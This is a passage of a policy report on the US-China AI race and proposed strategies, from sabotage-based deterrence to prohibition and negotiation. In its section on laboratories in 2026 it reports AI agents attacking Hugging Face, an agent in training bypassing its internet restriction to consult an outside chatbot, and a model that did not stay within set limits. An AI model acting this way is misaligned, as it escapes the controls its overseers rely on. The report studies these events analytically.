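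Taiwan adds a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. Taiwan's chip factories also give China and the United States a reason for restraint, because a war could destroy the factories. That reason is weaker for China if American export controls prevent it from buying the best chips. Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China may therefore give it slightly more reason to avoid a war, whatever their effect on America's lead.

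A race might also encourage countries to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Faster weapons leave people less time to think, and a country falling behind might automate its response to keep its threats credible. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to launch missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership, is a precedent. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that all would do so.

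Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who argues that an AI programmed to assume that people act rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also learn how to trick the system. On the other hand, AI might make calmer decisions than frightened people. The case against giving AI such decisions rests on precedent and on known weaknesses of AI, since Rendall and colleagues give no example of a state that has handed a launch decision to a modern AI system.

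Smaller wars could draw in the great powers too. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model this risk by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers take opposing sides in them, how often this leads to escalation, and how often attempts to de-escalate fail. They do not estimate these quantities, but the formula makes the last one look especially important. If diplomacy succeeds 95 per cent of the time and AI reduces that to 90 per cent, the risk doubles, because failures rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

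AI could make diplomacy fail more often by shortening the time for decisions and filling the news with convincing fakes. Autonomous weapons could also make it harder for a great power to restrain an ally or deny its own involvement. No smaller conflict during the Cold War led to a war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to direct communication and having hours to decide. They note that 61 conflicts involving at least one state were under way in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They cite Sudan, where six outside states are involved, as an example of the danger.

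Smaller wars also let countries test military AI, and the results may speed up the race. A government at risk of defeat might deploy a system it had barely checked, and a state short of officials might let AI run its intelligence services or administration. Kempkey and colleagues regard this link between smaller wars and loss of control as the most speculative part of their paper. It depends on such governments getting very capable AI, and on unsafe systems being faster or more useful than reliable ones, though an army might well prefer a weaker system that follows orders.

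### Three ways a race could end

In December 2025, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* set out what might follow if countries failed to agree on limits and AI came to do most AI research. The leader's advantage would then keep growing, and the race would end in one of three ways:

- One superpower gains permanent dominance over the world.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader, starting a major war.
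- People lose control of the AI, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The followers are likely to attack the leader if progress is predictable or the leader's programme is visible, because they can then see when their last chance to stop it is coming. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but the race would then continue until one state dominates or humans lose control of AI.

Middle powers are in a particularly bad position because they can neither win the race nor stop it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold essential chips or machinery, but in the model the superpowers replace these supplies within a few years. A smaller country might instead support one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". Suppose its protector has a 50 per cent chance of winning, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war and an 80 per cent chance of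 keeping control of its AI. If these chances are independent, the wager has a 32 per cent chance of success, and even if it succeeds, the protector might not respect the smaller country's sovereignty.

The three endings follow largely from the assumptions. If the leader's advantage always grows and nobody reaches an agreement, somebody has to win unless a war or a disaster comes first. But the followers might steal the leader's model, or the leader might get stuck. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* discusses a plateau in AI progress in less detail and warns that weaker AI could still threaten nuclear deterrence, cause mass unemployment and spread personalised propaganda. The paper acknowledges that it cannot forecast that world well, though a plateau may be the more likely outcome.

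### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that the long period before AGI arrives may be the most dangerous, because countries will know that something powerful is coming but will be unsure what their rivals can do or how they will react. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter wait would leave less time for a mistake, if governments could observe one another's progress.

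Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises easier to manage. It might predict how an enemy would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to an economy. If rival governments had similar forecasts, they might misread each other less often. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements, and that the growth it brought might ease conflicts over scarce resources.

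Kreps's historical example only partly supports her conclusion. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Cuban missile crisis came 13 years later, so the arrival of a powerful technology did not end the uncertainty. She assumes that governments and companies would disclose signs of progress, such as test results or the computing power they used, but recognises that a country that did so might fall behind a rival that did not. Her argument therefore supports openness more than speed, and a race may give countries reason to hide more.

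Her argument also seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which more information about capabilities increases the danger. Both could be right, because better information could stop a government from starting a war by mistake and still push two evenly matched laboratories to cut corners on safety. An agreement to share information would be safer if it also let each side see what precautions the other was taking.

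Other advocates of speed argue that falling behind is dangerous in itself. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a long American lead partly for safety, because the United States could then use some of it to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion. *Racing to the Precipice* gives him some support. In its model, with an enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 90 to 50 per cent.

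However, a country has to gain a lead before it can use it to make AI safer, and the extra risks it takes to get ahead might cancel out the safety the lead was supposed to provide. Once ahead, its leaders might also prefer to keep going. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would neither attack first nor resist American terms, and that Washington would use its lead to make AI safe. They see little sign that the Trump administration plans to do so. Falling behind could hurt a country, but it need not be fatal if nuclear deterrence holds or the rival's lead is short, so a government that treats every lost month as a step towards conquest will accept too much risk.

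### What the laboratories did in 2026

No two states have openly raced to superintelligence, so the best evidence about how competitors behave comes from companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, writes in the RAND collection that companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months in 2023, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new one. Better testing methods explain part of the change. Brundage thinks competition explains some of the rest, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all adopted policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did.

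Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI safety, so its change of policy is good evidence that competition affects even cautious developers.

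Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

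OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. OpenAI's competitors continued to introduce new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, eight days later.

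These pauses count against a simple version of the race models, in which a company with close competitors never stops. They fit Roussel and colleagues' model better, because OpenAI held back once the danger was hard to deny. But its motives may have had little to do with human extinction. It already faced a Senate investigation, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. A secret government project might not face such pressure.

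The pauses also followed accidents, whereas Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to stop before building a model it could not make safe. Stopping after an accident works only if people survive it and are still in control. It would be much stronger evidence of restraint if a company or government held back a system for many months, before any accident, while a rival overtook it.

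## What strategies have been proposed, and what does each assume?

The pauses that companies made after accidents in 2026 mostly lasted weeks. Strategists have proposed more durable arrangements, from sabotaging a rival's AI to banning superintelligence everywhere. Most of these strategists want to avoid both a war between the United States and China and an AI that escapes its makers' control. Their recommendations differ largely because they disagree about how fast AI will improve and how well rival governments can monitor and trust each other.

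### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, assumes that several states stay near the frontier of AI. It recommends nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, ensure that companies guard the weights of their strongest models, and require safeguards that stop models from explaining how to make a pathogen. The paper also recommends competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply. To deter rival states, it relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

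Under MAIM, each power watches the others' leading AI projects. If one power seems to be bidding for dominance, its rivals secretly interfere, for example by corrupting a training run. If that doesn't work, they attack its data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, with missiles. A government that expects this has little reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position because frontier AI is so easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it safer by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack.

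The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to wreck an AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can build an arrangement they can verify.

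MAIM can work only if rivals can see what they are supposed to deter. Frontier data centres are hard to hide because they are enormous and give off a lot of heat, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories' security is too lax to keep out a capable state. But satellite images can't show whether the AI running in a data centre is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. Three RAND researchers criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

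Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that a spy agency recognises 90 per cent of real bids but also raises a false alarm about 10 per cent of the other projects. Only about a third of its alarms would then be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that posed no such threat. Security that protects a laboratory's model weights from terrorists also makes spying harder for foreign agents, so nonproliferation works against deterrence unless that security can stop a criminal gang but not a state.

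The critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research on its successors without people. But by Anthropic's own figures, AI already completes about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, and nobody has said what share should prompt a foreign government to resort to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining what counts as devastating, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. That comparison supports them less than it seems to, because a recursion, unlike a national blackout, could begin with no outward sign.

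According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years. The earlier arithmetic mostly supports them. With an r of 1.9, the fastest case in the table, ten doublings of software capability took 1.7 years, but the last five, a 32-fold gain, took just over three months. Rivals who waited for proof would therefore have very little time to respond, though they would have plenty if they recognised the early stage. Mazarr adds that a country which reached superintelligence before the attack came could use it to prevent the attack.

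Even a visible, well-timed threat of sabotage might not deter a country. Rehman and his co-authors point out that the country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that rivals could push it towards safer methods by aiming their threats at its riskiest ones. If it carried on regardless, it would have shown its intentions, and other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja thus seem to concede that sabotage alone may not deter a determined government. The real deterrent would then be whatever follows sabotage, which might be war.

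The critics' greatest fear is escalation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and he and his colleagues expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say this risk comes from superintelligence races in general, since frightened states would consider attacking even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They are right, but a government that publicly adopts MAIM also tells its armed forces to prepare such attacks and its rivals to expect them, which could make a mistaken attack more likely.

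Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, question the premise that one country could get far enough ahead to frighten the others, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and cyber commands need little prompting to prepare, because their job is to watch rivals' technology and plan to disrupt it. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what alarmed governments might do than as a policy for calming them.

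### Primacy and export controls

Advocates of primacy want the United States, or a coalition of democracies, to reach superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He proposes securing the laboratories against spies, building the data centres and power stations in America or allied democracies, and putting the work under a national project as AGI approaches. The winning coalition would then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted its rules.

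This strategy assumes that the lead will be long enough to bring a decisive advantage, that China will let it happen, and that the AI will stay under human control. Reasons to doubt the first two assumptions appear earlier in this report. Dario Amodei and others call the strategy the "entente". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls it "fundamentally flawed" even for someone who cares only about American security. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so the winner of the race would be the first to lose control of one.

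Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, proposes a variant in a 2026 book that partly answers Tegmark. The United States would build a lead over China, then use it to slow down at the dangerous stage and work on safety without being overtaken. The present lead of two or three months would allow time for a round of careful testing, but probably not for developing a new science of alignment. If export controls cut China's rate of progress by a quarter, the lead would grow by about three months a year, so a three-month lead would take three years to reach twelve months. On some forecasts, superintelligence would arrive before then. A future president might also prefer not to slow down once the United States was ahead.

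Chips are the obvious place to build a lead, but over the past year the United States has loosened some of its export controls on them and tightened others. It allowed Nvidia's H200 to go to China, then on 16 November 2026 introduced a rule that, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, aims to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

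That rule is evidence that the earlier controls leaked. Controls appear to have limited the number of chips China has more than the quality of its best models, since Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months despite the large American lead in computing power. But nobody knows what Chinese laboratories would have built with free access to chips, and the founder of DeepSeek has called the embargo his main problem. If superintelligence depends on running millions of AI researchers at once, the gap in chips could matter more later than it does now.

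The controls also need to last, which depends on politics. President Trump suggested in a television interview that he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would keep the lead in chips constant instead of increasing it. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips.

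### Pacing

Dario Amodei once wanted the democracies to build powerful AI first. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. First, outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The companies would then coordinate how fast they advance, and eventually governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Employees in the industry signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

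Pacing assumes that only a few companies matter, that each can tell whether the others are keeping their commitments, and that evaluators can recognise a dangerous model before it does damage. Anthropic's pre-release checks missed serious misalignment in its models, which casts some doubt on the last assumption.

A company that refuses to slow down could overtake the others. In the race models described earlier, a close competitor makes the leader careless, and Anthropic has already weakened one pledge because of competition. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The order of steps in Amodei's plan partly addresses these problems. Evaluators can tell each company and the government what the other companies are doing. This does not slow anyone down by itself, but nobody could keep an agreement on speed without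 that knowledge. The plan still needs a government willing to deal with a company that stays out, and the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments, such as those in its accord with six companies.

### Restraint

A country that is ahead can also try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would never use powerful AI to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival. This is meant to protect the United States from a preventive attack, and they compare it with times in the Cold War when the country arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war. Private ownership of the AI laboratories would not reassure a rival much. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google's AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

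The reassurance need not be perfect. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that America would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then trample China. Together these estimates imply a 12 per cent chance of China being trampled. If the leaders thought a preventive war carried a 10 per cent risk of destroying China, they might attack. If American diplomacy halved the last estimate, to 20 per cent, the overall danger would fall to 6 per cent and they would do better to wait.

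Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The "power shift" problem is that the United States might lose almost nothing by breaking a promise once it is overwhelmingly strong, even if it has good reason to keep that promise today. The "type shift" problem is that a country's aims can change, as described earlier.

Because of these obstacles, most of the usual ways states show good faith don't work. Making a sacrifice proves little, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice to avoid an attack while it prepared to dominate. Public promises work if breaking them would be embarrassing, but American voters might not punish a president who broke his word to China and gained by it, and a country that dominated the world would have little to fear from foreign opinion.

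Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising. The United States would place something valuable in escrow and get it back only if it kept its word. The power shift problem applies here too. A deposit of $500 billion is about 1.6 per cent of America's annual output, but if AI made the economy ten times as large, it would be only 0.16 per cent, and losing it would matter much less.

A stronger guarantee would be to build AI that cannot or will not help one country trample on another's sovereignty. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, or limit what the chips can run. At present they can't make a model refuse anything reliably, and chips with such limits might take several years to develop. China would also need to be sure that there was no secret data centre, that nobody had secretly retrained the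 model, and that the model would not help to build a successor without the same restrictions. An AI that permanently resisted changes to its principles would also be dangerous, because its developers could not correct it if they had chosen those principles badly.

Patell and Guest accept that none of these measures would be enough if China were certain that America would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. They suggest combining several, and argue that a rival with some doubt about this would need much less reassurance. Regular talks would help, partly because they would show whether anyone believed the promises.

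### Prohibition

Others want nobody to build superintelligence, at least for now. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama.

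Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how people used them. The signatories would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to enforce. People could keep using existing AI.

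The plan depends on superintelligence needing large numbers of chips that inspectors can find. Better methods erode any limit on computing power. If a dangerous model needed 100 times more computing power than the treaty allows, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds every year, the limit would stop working after a little more than four years. The draft therefore also restricts research, but research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that progress in AI could make their scheme less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

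Hendrycks and Khoja object that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless somebody can detect a violation and stop it. The draft treaty includes many provisions for detection, but the last resort against a country that cheats or never signs would probably be sabotage or force, as it is under MAIM. Unlike under MAIM, the signatories would have agreed on the rule first, and a country could show inspectors that it was obeying. Another advantage of a ban over both primacy and MAIM is that nobody has to judge correctly, in the middle of a race, how close a rival has come. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible or harmless, the world would lose whatever useful AI the ban had prevented, but not its security.

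### Resilience

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive whatever happens. The country would make its data centres, chips and networks hard to knock out and develop defences against other countries' AI-enabled weapons as these appear. A rival would then gain little by attacking, and Washington would have less reason to panic if the rival got ahead. Frelinger and Mueller, who are RAND researchers, say this strategy would neither win the AI race nor slow it. They borrow from measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

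Mazarr's strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI. The United States would watch foreign programmes closely, keep up in AI, and prepare its whole society for disruption through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at working when systems fail. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives anyone absolute power. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate shocks, such as a home-made pathogen, an attack on the power grid or a model that gets out of control.

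Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, so each could safely wait. MAIM would have each side leave its AI open to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting it too well could look like a drastic escalation. A government can't follow both pieces of advice. If American data centres were scattered, hidden and well defended, China could not reliably sabotage them, and inspectors would find it harder to verify a pause or a ban.

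Resilience does not work well against a sudden leap to superintelligence, or against loss of control. The backup power and hidden sites that protect AI from an enemy could also make it harder for its owners to switch off. Mazarr would include alignment and control work in the programme, and he admits that a single, obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could change leaders' calculations. But he argues that even then, a country confident it could absorb a shock would be slower to start a war.

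Resilience is useful under almost any forecast. A hospital with working backups is better off whether the attacker is a superintelligence or a teenage hacker. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends resilience and risk management even to people whose main concern is beating China. But resilience costs money every year, and voters rarely give governments credit for averting disasters.

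### Negotiation

Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued for talks on limiting AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2023). They drew on the history of nuclear weapons, in which two hostile governments competed for decades and still agreed on limits. They considered the United States and China the only AI superpowers, so they thought Joe Biden and Xi Jinping could begin the work. The two leaders would meet privately to compare their fears, then take advice from experts from both countries. A world body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might follow.

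A plan that relies on an agreement between two governments assumes that both fear some of the same things and can control what their companies build. It also assumes that the technology will stay in few enough hands for such an agreement to cover it. Open-weight models make that less likely every year.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next large step came in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington and both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November (statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

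The incident channel may be the most useful part. If a runaway American agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But someone in America would have to notice the break-in first, and OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack in July.

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set minimum safety rules, and that Trump said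 they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a small financial news site, so its report is weak evidence for such a large claim.

The next day Bessent announced, more specifically, that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because an officer who has five seconds to approve a list of targets would count as involved. Neither government could easily check what the other's software does in a war, and Bessent did not describe how they might do so.

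Sceptics think the talks mainly help China. In Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said that Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", and Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that the United States had gained nothing strategically. Delay does suit China if it is catching up. But the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the summit, so the talks have not stopped it from competing.

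George Chen of The Asia Group, another consultancy, was more hopeful in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He thinks the two governments may want to start with something easy, such as farm trade, and build trust for harder subjects like AI and chips. There is some precedent in nuclear diplomacy, where Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. But some forecasters expect AI to transform itself in far less than nine years. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

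Governments can combine several of these strategies, as the United States already does with talks and export controls. But some of them conflict, because a country cannot leave its data centres open to sabotage and also harden them, or promise restraint while it seeks dominance.

| Strategy | Key assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (MAIM) | Rivals can see a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it in time without starting a war | A major project that foreign intelligence missed, or limited sabotage that led to open fighting |
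| Primacy | The leader gains a decisive advantage, and its AI obeys | Rivals that keep matching each new model within months, or a frontier system its makers cannot control |
| A lead spent on safety | Export controls can lengthen the lead, and leaders will use it to slow down | Tighter controls with no growth in the lead, or a leader that gains time and keeps racing |
| Pacing | The few companies that matter will slow down together | A major developer that refuses, overtakes the rest and suffers no penalty |
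| Restraint | Rivals' fears depend partly on American intentions, which promises and guarantees can show | Rivals that prepare an attack despite costly, verified guarantees |
| Prohibition | Superintelligence needs large numbers of chips that inspectors can find | Frontier training on a small, easily hidden set of chips |
| Resilience | AI's dangers arrive gradually and a prepared society can absorb them | A sudden leap in capability that defeats well-prepared defences |
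| Negotiation | Both governments share some fears and can check each other's promises | Years of talks with no limit that either side can verify, or a serious incident that the channel fails to report |
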